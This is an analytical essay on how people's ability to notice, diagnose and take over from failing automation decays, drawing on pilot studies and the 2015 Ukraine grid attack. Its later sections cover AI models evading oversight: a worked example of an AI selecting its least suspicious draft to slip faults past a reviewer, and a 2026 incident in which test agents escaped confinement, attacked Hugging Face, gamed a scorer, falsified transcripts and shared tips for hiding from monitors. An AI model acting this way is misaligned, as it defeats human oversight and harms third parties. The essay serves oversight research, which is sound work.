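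Calculating fuel is mental work, but it is still executing. Volz separately interviewed six experienced pilots, who thought that learning to calculate by hand gave people a rough sense of what the answer should be. A pilot with that sense can see when a computer's fuel figure looks wrong. If they are right, people who stop calculating will eventually get worse at noticing too. This is a reasonable guess, but the tests didn't check it because they scored only the calculations.

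*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with another work, is a study of 24 experienced airline pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months before, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Their skills in collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed more vulnerable than their skills in predicting, planning and communicating. They also seemed more likely to forget how the autopilot and flight computer work together than how the flight controls and engines work.

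That would matter for diagnosing if it holds elsewhere. An engineer might forget how an AI review service handles a long change but still be able to read the code perfectly well. However, the study had only eight pilots in each group and relied largely on the researchers' own coding of what pilots said and did. It also found many weaknesses that were unrelated to time away. For instance, half of the pilots had trouble entering or checking a holding pattern, and current pilots did no better than the others.

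### Sixteen pilots and three false instruments

Casner and colleagues came closest to testing all three abilities in the same people. Their 16 pilots flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. During that year, automation had mostly handled the tasks that the experiment would ask them to do.

In the simulator, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments. They made the pilot's own altimeter lag and later skewed the pilot's own heading indicator, which shows the direction of flight. In both cases, other cockpit instruments still gave the right reading. For the third fault, they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. A second pilot, who worked with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but didn't help with the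 faults.

| Pilots who... | False altitude | False heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 16 (100%) |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 (69%) | 10 (63%) | 15 (94%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 (81%) | 9 (56%) | 15 (94%) |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 12 (75%) | 6 (38%) | 15 (94%) |

Across the three faults, pilots noticed the problem in 47 of 48 cases and diagnosed it in 37, but avoided the consequences in only 15. If pilots lost their thinking skills but kept their manual ones, we might have expected more of them to fail at diagnosing the fault than at controlling the aircraft.

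The false airspeed is the clearest exception to the usual summary. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed it, even though they had no correct airspeed to compare it with. Fifteen also flew on until the stall warning went off, so at least 14 did both. On the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, but only five increased engine power. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had between four and 13.

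We can't conclude that the pilots' manual control had failed instead. When the altimeter was wrong, all five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did. Even a pilot with perfect control will fly to the wrong height if they trust a false altimeter. Many pilots may have diagnosed the fault only after they had strayed, and a stall warning that contradicts a high airspeed reading is a strong clue. The results show whether each pilot found the cause, but not how long it took.

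*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, gives the same figures under a headline about weakening cognitive skills. It describes the false heading as the easiest fault to diagnose, although it was by far the hardest. Fewer pilots let the false heading affect their flying than any other fault, and some stayed on course without ever identifying it, so avoiding trouble is apparently poor evidence that a pilot has diagnosed the cause.

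The near-perfect score for noticing may overstate how well pilots notice faults on ordinary flights. The pilots knew they were in an experiment, were flying an unfamiliar route, and were asked about every two minutes what they were thinking about. On an ordinary night flight without those questions, more of them might have missed a lagging altimeter. In van den Eijkel and colleagues' simulator experiment, which hid its faults among other flights, eight of 20 pilots on autopilot noticed ice only as the aircraft began to stall. Casner and colleagues' result shows that pilots can still recognise a faulty instrument after years of relying on an alarm to detect it, if something keeps them looking.

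#### Finding the way without the computer

The best evidence that mental skills fade without practice comes from another part of the same experiment, in which the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer. All had learned to do this in their early training, but none still practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) without a significant error. Seven misjudged where the missed approach should begin, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Four pilots missed five assigned altitudes between them, by nearly 4,700 feet on average, after reading them from the chart and saying them aloud.

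All but one of the pilots could still tune the equipment, and all but one could fly to the beacon. They went wrong because they lost track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next. The flight computer and its map normally provide this situation awareness. In 1971, by contrast, people had forgotten the procedures themselves.

Their hand control was better, but not as secure as the usual summary implies. With the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director all off, the pilots let their speed stray by more than 10 knots in only three of 48 cases on the approach. On the much busier missed approach, they did so in 12 of 32 cases (38%), compared with two of 32 (6%) when they steered by hand but kept the automatic throttle and flight director on. These figures follow the article's table. Its text says that the pilots did worse with the aids on, and Werfelman repeats both versions.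 The table is more plausible, because an automatic throttle controls speed. Only two of the pilots said they practised with everything off at least sometimes.

The pilots made significant errors in 34 of the 336 assignments in that condition (10%), compared with 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%). The tasks and limits differ too much for an exact comparison, but navigation was clearly the weaker skill, since its altitude errors were also far larger. Still, a pilot who misses one speed in three during a missed approach has not kept her control skills fully intact.

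#### Decay, or a wandering mind?

Casner and colleagues think that pilots lose these mental skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. Pilots' answers to regular questions about their thoughts give this some support. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (r = 0.76). Mind-wandering had no such relation to errors in hand control.

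With 16 pilots, the larger correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, and the smaller one could be close to zero. The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that pilots whose minds habitually wander may have lost skill over the years, but these pilots may just have been paying less attention during the session, and their skills could be intact. Because the researchers measured wandering and errors in the same sessions, the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

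The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so pilots may always have made errors like these when navigating by radio beacon, especially at an airport where most of those tested had never landed. The only comparison within the group offers little support for decay. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training, and they did no better on any of the three faults than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

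So the experiment measured how well these pilots performed unaided on one occasion, and can't show how quickly skills fade. Leonidov nevertheless cites it as showing that cognitive skills decline by about 30% over four months, and uses that figure in a formula for how often pilots should practise. By his formula, pilots would fall below his minimum of 80% of their original skill after about two and a half months. Casner and colleagues report no such decline. In their article, 30% is the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with mind-wandering, and four months is the length of the break from flying in the 1971 experiment. Leonidov may have combined the two.

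Casner's explanation, given to the news service Inside Science, is that people repeat hand-eye skills, such as tying shoes, until they no longer have to think about them, whereas cognitive skills require them to stop and think. This is plausible for holding a heading, but less reassuring for code reviewers and accountants, who can do hardly any of their work without thinking.

### Three timescales

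People can lose track of what a system is doing within hours, forget a procedure over a few months, or never learn it. A single ranking of the three abilities would mix these timescales, so the table ranks the abilities separately for each one, starting with what people lose soonest.

| Timescale | What people lack | Order of loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Attention and situation awareness | Noticing, diagnosing, executing | Fairly high that executing lasts longest; low for the order of the other two |
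| Months without practice | Knowledge and skills they once had | Remembered steps and calculations, then hand control; diagnosing probably close to the steps; noticing unknown | Moderate that hand control outlasts remembered steps; low for diagnosing |
| Years, as staff change | Skills they never learned | Diagnosing, noticing, executing | Low to moderate that diagnosing goes first; low for the rest |

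#### Minutes to hours

Attention erodes fastest. Mackworth's volunteers were missing signals after half an hour, and the 747 pilots' minds wandered nearly three times as often on autopilot as when they flew without aids on the same day. Diagnosing suffers next, or at the same time, because someone who has stopped following the system has to work out its current state before explaining what went wrong. Skills such as flying an aircraft or reading code take longer than an afternoon to lose.

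People can still get slightly worse at executing, as did those in Endsley and Kaber's control task whose computer had been carrying out their choices. This decline seems to come from having to get back into the work, and they could presumably have overcome it within the session.

The order of noticing and diagnosing is much less certain. Endsley and Kiris found that people who had let an expert system choose their route still knew the basic facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant, which suggests that diagnosing erodes first. But Mackworth's volunteers had to catch a brief signal, while Endsley and Kiris's participants had facts that stayed available on a screen. When a failure is silent and leaves no lasting trace, noticing probably erodes first. When the evidence stays in view, people may see it but not understand it.

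#### Months without practice

There is reasonably good evidence that people forget procedures before they lose hand control. The 1971 experiment found this directly, and the difference between cognitive and physical tasks in Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis supports it. It also fits Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, in which long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots but mostly stayed within limits. The main reason for caution is that the larger meta-analysis found that skills involving movement also decline substantially within a year. Pilots probably keep their hand control because they learned it so thoroughly, so it can't be expected to last as well in someone who learned it in a week.

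Diagnosing is harder to rank. It depends on recalling knowledge and making calculations, which suggests that it fades about as fast as remembered steps. Lubold and colleagues' finding about knowledge of the autopilot fits this, but 15 of 16 pilots could explain a false airspeed after years with an alarm to do it for them. To settle the question, a study would need to give the same experienced people unfamiliar faults before and after months without practice, and none of these studies did.

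The direct evidence on noticing conflicts. After about three months of using AI, the Polish doctors found fewer growths without it, but the Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline. The pilots caught 47 of 48 faults, which suggests that people keep the ability to recognise a problem for years if they are looking for one. They may instead lose the habit of looking, which can disappear quickly and perhaps return quickly too.

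This ranking looks different for office work, which has no equivalent of hand control. A reviewer who takes the work back relies entirely on knowledge and judgement, so on this timescale her ability to execute probably fades along with her ability to diagnose. She may lose less than a pilot, since she usually has the text in front of her and can look things up.

#### Between generations of staff

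An organisation can lose a skill even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose 15% of the software company's engineers leave each year, and everyone who replaces them learns the job with AI. After five years, about 44% of the engineers will have learned to review code by hand (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), and after ten years, about 20%. The rate of loss depends on staff turnover and on how the company trains people.

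Diagnosing is probably the first ability that newcomers fail to acquire. In Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, the gap between people with and without AI was largest on questions about debugging, although that comparison was exploratory. Even among the 747 pilots, all 16 remembered considerable practice in flying by hand and navigating by beacon from their early training, but only 13 remembered considerable practice with puzzling instrument readings. Trainees can practise flying by hand on any flight, but they can practise diagnosing only when something goes wrong or an instructor sets up a problem.

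Noticing may erode next, because people who only watch a system get less practice at recognising its faults. In Kessel and Wickens's study, students who had controlled a system by hand were better at detecting failures when they later watched it, and those who only ever watched did not catch up. Executing comes last mainly because professions such as aviation still teach it to everyone at the start. Casner and colleagues warn that their finding that hand control lasts may no longer hold if airlines reduce that early training. A company that hires programmers straight onto coding agents may already have removed that training, in which case its new staff would lack all three abilities.

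## Which ability decides whether a takeover succeeds?

The ability that declines first may not be the one that decides whether a takeover succeeds, because people may still be good enough at it, or the automation may fail in a way that doesn't require it. The outcome also depends on how much time people have and whether they can switch the system off first and think afterwards.

### A chain with a deadline

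In 1976 Curry and Gai, whose work Gawron reviews, divided the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. If a takeover needs all three steps, its chance of success is

chance of noticing × chance of diagnosing once noticed × chance of executing once diagnosed

Suppose the software company's engineers notice 90% of the review service's failures, diagnose 60% of those they notice, and successfully do the work by hand in 80% of those they diagnose. They then take over successfully in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, or 43%, of all failures, even though they succeed at each step more than half the time. The table shows how much the company could raise that figure by improving each ability alone.

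| Ability improved | Success if its chance rises by 0.1 | Success if its failures halve |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (0.9) | 0.480 | 0.456 |
| Diagnosing (0.6) | 0.504 | 0.576 |
| Executing (0.8) | 0.486 | 0.486 |

Adding 0.1 to one chance adds 0.1 times the product of the other two, so the weakest ability always repays the same improvement most. The middle column makes the difference look small, but to gain 0.1 in noticing the engineers would have to stop missing anything at all. Halving the failures is probably a fairer comparison, and it puts diagnosing well ahead. (If a drill in executing costs a tenth as much as one in diagnosing, the company may still want to start there.)

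The three steps also have to fit into the time available. Suppose a release will go out to customers an hour after the service fails, and reading the changes in it takes 20 minutes. An engineer who notices the failure after 10 minutes has 30 minutes left to find the cause, which we assume gives her the 60% chance above. If she notices after 30 minutes, she has only 10 minutes left, and that chance might drop to 30%. Her chance of a successful takeover then falls from 0.432 to 0.216. Her manager might conclude that she has become half as good at diagnosing, even though the only difference is that she started later.

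How quickly people start to respond depends heavily on the fault. Gawron describes a simulator experiment by Beringer and Harris in which 24 pilots responded to a sudden roll within 1 to 5 seconds. When the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly, they took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes. A correct diagnosis can also come too late to help, as may have happened to the 747 pilots who diagnosed a false airspeed reading but still neared a stall.

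### When people can stop first

Now suppose the engineers can withdraw the service's permission to approve changes as soon as they notice a failure, without knowing its cause, and that this works 95% of the time. They prevent further harm in 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of failures. Diagnosing, which was the weakest of the three abilities, no longer affects the result. Noticing now limits success more than stopping does, since perfect noticing would raise success to 0.95 and a perfect stop would raise it only to 0.9.

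This success is more limited, though, because nobody has reviewed any changes. If the reviews can't wait, people must also do them by hand, and the chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684. That is still much higher than 0.432, because people can read code without knowing why the service failed. But 0.684 is probably too high, because an engineer who doesn't know that only long changes are affected has to read the short ones too.

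Diagnosis matters again when somebody has to decide whether to restart the service. If she doesn't know why it failed, it may fail again in the same way. She now has a week instead of an hour to find out, but her colleagues have to review everything by hand in the meantime. If they can't keep up, the queue grows every day, and so does the temptation to restart the service without knowing why it failed.

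People are also more willing to report a problem when a stop takes little time. In the earlier signal detection example, the reviewer's best threshold caught only about one fault in ten, because she treated misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, her best threshold drops to the midpoint, where she catches 84% of the faults. Most of her stops will then be needless, which colleagues will tolerate if each one takes two minutes but not if it takes the afternoon.

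### Which systems allow a stop

Bainbridge sorted processes by how cheaply people can shut them down and how fast they fail. She placed processes that people shut down by hand between plants that can cheaply shut themselves down and aircraft, which must be kept stable. Manual shutdown works only if people can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

If a failure unfolds over slightly more than a few seconds, people may be able to "buy time" with well-drilled responses. Bainbridge wrote that this requires operators to practise often on a simulator that reproduces the process accurately, and training designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response needs more actions than a person can make in time, some should be automatic and a highly practised operator should make the rest. These responses still depend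 on diagnosis, but the training designers do much of it beforehand, so an operator who meets a failure they didn't foresee may skilfully carry out the wrong response.

Drilled responses are too slow for a process that can fail within seconds and without warning, such as Bainbridge's example of a pressurised water reactor. She thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

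Bainbridge did not rank the abilities, but her distinctions suggest which one matters most in each case.

| System | First response | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to stop, such as a code review service | Stop it | Noticing |
| Costly to stop, but safe to leave for several minutes, such as some chemical plants | Find out what is happening, then shut down or recover | Diagnosing |
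| Has to keep running, such as an aircraft in flight | Stabilise it by hand, then look for the cause | Executing, then diagnosing |
| Fails within seconds without warning, such as a pressurised water reactor | Automatic response | The designers' foresight |

A system can move between these rows. The software company can stop its review service with little disruption on an ordinary day, but not when it has to fix a security hole that attackers are already using.

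### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine to cut off about 225,000 customers. The US government now attributes the attack to Russian state hackers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a public alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The case is a useful test of the model because the companies noticed, stopped, executed and diagnosed at quite different times.

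The fullest official account is *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a restricted version of the alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. It is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves. The account gets some independent support from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity companies. Members of the SANS team had seen some of the technical data.

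#### Noticing too late, then at once

The companies failed to notice the intruders for months. SANS and E-ISAC think they gained access at least six months before the attack. At one company, the intruders began by creating new accounts for themselves, and ICS-CERT believes monitoring accounts would have alerted administrators weeks before the power went off.

Operators needed no skill to notice the attack once it began. The intruders locked them out of their keyboards and mice, and the operators watched their cursors move across the screen as the intruders opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of the network. The intruders operated breakers at more than 50 substations this way.

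#### Forty minutes and the wrong account

*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), written by engineers at the power-grid equipment maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, gives the most detailed timeline. The intruders opened the first breaker at 3:30 p.m., attacked the second company a minute later and reached the third at about 4:00. At 4:10, staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the intruders were using, but the intruders continued with a second one. Staff then shut down the whole control system, and finally the remote connection the intruders had used to get in. The attack lasted about an hour. One company cut off remote access during the attack, but only in time to save a single substation.

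The operators could see that somebody else was in control, but they didn't know how many ways in that person had. Stopping the intruder still took some diagnosis, because staff had to know what to cut. Cutting everything at once would have taken less. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an assessment from January 2016, points out that a distribution network keeps supplying power without its control system unless something changes its state, for example by opening a breaker. The companies therefore had a way to stop the intruder with fairly little disruption.

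Shutting down the control system takes away the operators' view of the network, and few people would do that in the middle of a blackout unless they had rehearsed it. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies rehearse cutting off whole sections of their networks and running on manual operation alone. CISA advises companies to plan how to operate or shut down safely, assuming the control system is working against them. None of the Ukrainian companies had such a plan.

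Their understanding of the attack remained patchy that day. Automated calls flooded the phone lines of two companies. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, which serves the Kyiv region, recorded this as a technical failure at its call centre. It later said that without its control screens or its customers' calls, it had not known where the power was off. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the other company's technical director did announce that outsiders had tampered with the control system. In March 2016, ICS-CERT still did not know what part BlackEnergy, the malware that all three companies had found on their computers, had played in the attack.

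#### Closing the breakers by hand

By then, customers had been back on power for more than two months. Crews had driven to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode, and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the attack began, and restoration across all the companies took three to six hours, according to SANS. The crews could restore power without knowing how the intruders had got in. They had no alternative to working by hand, since the intruders had wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to some of the substations.

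ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to the companies' experience of operating their networks by hand, and warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. SANS also doubts that more automated companies could restore large parts of their networks this way. The crews may have had plenty of practice, because Sobczak and Behr describe the affected regions as used to power cuts, and Bainbridge expected operators to gain experience from frequent alarms. But skill can't have been enough, because the breakers also had to have a manual mode and the companies needed enough people to send to dozens of substations on one evening.

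Different abilities decided different parts of the outcome. Better noticing in the months before might have prevented the blackout. On the day, a faster stop would have kept it smaller, and executing kept it short. Diagnosing decided when the companies could go back to normal. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their own networks. This was another restart decision, and the companies could take that long over it only because their staff could keep the power on by hand.

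This evidence supports only cautious conclusions. Whitehead and colleagues and the SANS and E-ISAC analysis both draw on the American interviews, so the accounts are not fully independent, and staff have some reason to describe their own recovery favourably. Nobody attacked a more automated company in the same way that day, so the claim that manual experience made the difference is an informed judgement. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, reports that the industry now monitors its networks much better but still runs the grid from dispatch centres. Better monitoring should help staff notice an attack, but it is still unclear whether crews elsewhere could close the breakers.

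### Where the model misleads

Multiplying the chances of noticing, diagnosing and executing is correct only if each chance is measured on cases where the previous step succeeded. A company is more likely to test each ability separately on all its staff and multiply the averages. This gives the wrong answer because the abilities depend on the same knowledge. Gawron reports Curry and Gai's view that people make errors at any of the three steps when their mental model of the system doesn't match reality.

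Suppose half the engineers understand the review service well and half don't.

| | Noticing | Diagnosing | Executing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who understand the service | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Engineers who don't | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The averages for the three abilities are the same as in the first example, but the company succeeds 49% of the time instead of 43%. More importantly, its success depends mostly on who is on duty. If the company followed the weakest-link rule, it would train the second group only in diagnosing. Raising that group's diagnosing ability to 0.90 would increase the company's overall success rate to about 65%. Teaching the group how the service works might improve all three abilities, and if they fully caught up with the first group, the overall rate would rise to 81%.

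The model also treats all failed diagnoses alike, but a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. In the 1968 autopilot experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, some pilots misidentified which axis of control had failed (pitch, for instance, which raises and lowers the nose) or disengaged the wrong one. Disengaging the wrong axis leaves the faulty one running and makes the pilot take over work that the autopilot was doing properly. Other pilots disengaged the whole autopilot. Gawron lists this as an inappropriate response too, but it removes the fault without requiring the pilot to identify it, although the pilot then has to do more flying by hand. Gawron doesn't say how often each mistake happened or what it led to.

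Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose stopping the service is expensive, so the engineers do it only when they can't find the cause, and stopping it works 95% of the time. If they always recognise that they haven't found the cause, they either take over or stop the service successfully in 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.774 of failures. If they instead settle on a wrong cause in half of the cases they can't diagnose, and leave the service running, the figure falls to 0.603. The engineers diagnose equally well in both versions, so the drop comes entirely from not knowing when they have failed to find the cause.

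People sometimes act in order to diagnose. The staff who disabled one administrator account in Ukraine learned from the result that the intruders had another. Programmers often switch off part of a program to see whether a fault goes away. If each test has an independent 40% chance of revealing the cause, an engineer with time for three tests has a 78% chance of finding it. Someone who has become slow and clumsy at manual work gets through fewer tests and may mistake her own errors for the system's. Practice at executing may therefore be one of the better ways to improve diagnosing, even though executing comes last in the chain.

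## What changes when the system is a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, so it may have a reason to keep people from noticing what it is doing. A review service that checks only the first part of a long change doesn't also make the rest look sound, but a misaligned AI might. It can escape notice this way even if people have lost none of their skill.

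Suppose the reviewer who catches 84 of 100 planted faults and wrongly flags 16 of 100 clean changes is checking code from a misaligned AI that is trying to get a fault past her. The AI drafts ten versions, predicts how suspicious each will look to her, and submits the least suspicious. If its predictions are perfect and her impressions of the ten are independent, she catches the fault only when all ten would have looked suspicious enough to flag, which has a probability of 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. She flags clean changes almost as often, so anyone who estimated her sensitivity from her daily work would conclude that she can't tell faulty code from clean. But her skill would be intact, and she would still catch ordinary planted faults in a test as often as before.

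More skill helps. If she caught 95% of ordinary faults, she would catch 60% of those the AI selected from ten versions (0.95¹⁰). But the AI could then draft fifty versions, which would reduce her catch rate to 8%.

These figures are extremes, since a real AI would predict her impressions imperfectly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same risk for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent that can predict what people are unlikely to inspect can choose its plans, explanations and timing accordingly. The paper cites tests in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files. The incidents of 2026 give a partial answer to whether agents have hidden from people in this way outside tests.

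### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents taking the test apart from each other and off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

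| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | Advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
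| 5 July | An alert about an outage, which led them to an intrusion with administrator rights | Took the affected service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials among the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all |

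On 27 June the responders learned that the activity came from agents in a test, and that those agents were using a message board nobody had given them. But they didn't conclude that a person had to step in, so in the sense used here they had partly diagnosed the problem without noticing it.

On 5 July they stepped in, but they treated the problem as a security hole. They closed the hole, and rebuilding the damaged service happened to wipe the message board too. Nobody had yet asked why agents kept looking for ways out. The tests resumed on 7 July without a full diagnosis, and by the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

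Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took at most five days from the first breach. An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several signals of the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing which model had attacked it or who was running the model.

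On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network triggered an alert, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Once the two companies compared credentials, they realized within a day that they were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI got a useful alert eight days after the first breach and found the source one day later, but by then about eight weeks had passed since an internal team first saw the message board.

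### Other incidents, and what the delays show

Outsiders were also the first to notice when agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this for about two months and that agents made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective later worked out what had happened, helped by the fact that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

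On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had committed breaches going back to April, at least three months earlier. A company may spend part of the time between a breach and its disclosure investigating or deciding what to say, so that delay can be longer than the time it took anybody to notice.

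These cases show delays, but not that people had lost any skill. Nobody measured how well the staff could notice or diagnose such problems unaided, and we don't know whether they would have done better five years earlier. In the best documented case, people saw early signs and some of them understood part of what they saw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI itself blames weaknesses in how it escalated them. A company with skilled engineers can fail in the same way if the person who sees the message board doesn't tell the person who decides on the restart.

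#### Did the agents hide?

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also worked on falsifying their transcripts, the records of what each one did and how it reasoned. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false entries.

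But all the false entries the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. On the wiki, by contrast, agents shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, according to Fortune.

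So concealment doesn't explain why OpenAI was late in July. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a list of known incidents omits any that were successfully concealed. Wijk and colleagues have a partial answer. Many half-successful attempts are possible between crude tests and falsification that leaves no trace, and they would have expected to see some. That seems right for the transcripts they read, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. But they did not have the transcripts from the following week, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems, which could have made it easier to alter records.

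### Diagnosing an aim

The engineer who traced bad approvals to a lowered text limit had to find which part of the service had changed. With a misaligned AI, she would have to work out what it was trying to do, and more than one aim can explain the same actions.

In the July attack, for example, the agents were trying to pass a test, although Hugging Face's records suggested theft because they showed an intruder taking credentials and copying private data. Many of the agents already had answers that would have passed. They had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they kept looking for a way round a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. The attack could not have improved their scores. Their motive would have been very hard to infer from what they did to Hugging Face, because it depended on a mistaken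 belief. Investigators know of that belief because agents wrote it down in their reasoning and in messages to each other.

Even with those records, the two investigations reached somewhat different conclusions about why the agents cheated. OpenAI says a primary reason was that agents were trying to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would remove the agents' reason to go there only if they were looking for answers. OpenAI's main remedy, training agents to stop or ask when a task is impossible, fits both accounts. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

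#### Using one AI to explain another

The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity.

GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data when drawing one chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had the model look at the case again, it suggested that its first account might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than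 it was.

Wijk and colleagues never caught the model lying, but they say they can't rule out that it misled them without their noticing. They also say that without AI the work would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Any of the three could read a transcript, but a passage made little sense without a great deal of surrounding context, so spot checks were slow for reasons that had little to do with skill. Until their third visit, they thought that a recurring word, PHASEONE, meant a stage of a project, when it was actually an agent's name.

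Using a different developer's model to investigate a suspect AI would lower the risk that both have the same flaw. Hugging Face did this more or less by accident, after the commercial models it tried first refused to process records of an attack. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days. But a second model may still not be independent. Gan and Gan point out that it and a human reviewer can both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

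Stopping a misaligned AI can also make it harder to diagnose what went wrong. A programmer who switches off part of a program as a test can switch it on again, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the attack, so the researchers could not question it or see how it behaved when they changed the task. Most people would accept losing that information if the model had just broken into another company.

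Many questions remained open after the six days, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, which was outside the researchers' remit. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would deal with the causes. METR expects that to take weeks or months. OpenAI has found that one training run that contributed to the model rewarded elaborate cheating, and that such cheating became more common during the run, but says only that this *may* have contributed to the attack.

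#### Looking for a planted aim

Nobody can check a diagnosis of the July agents against a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made such a check possible by giving a language model a hidden aim themselves. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was or how the model had been trained.

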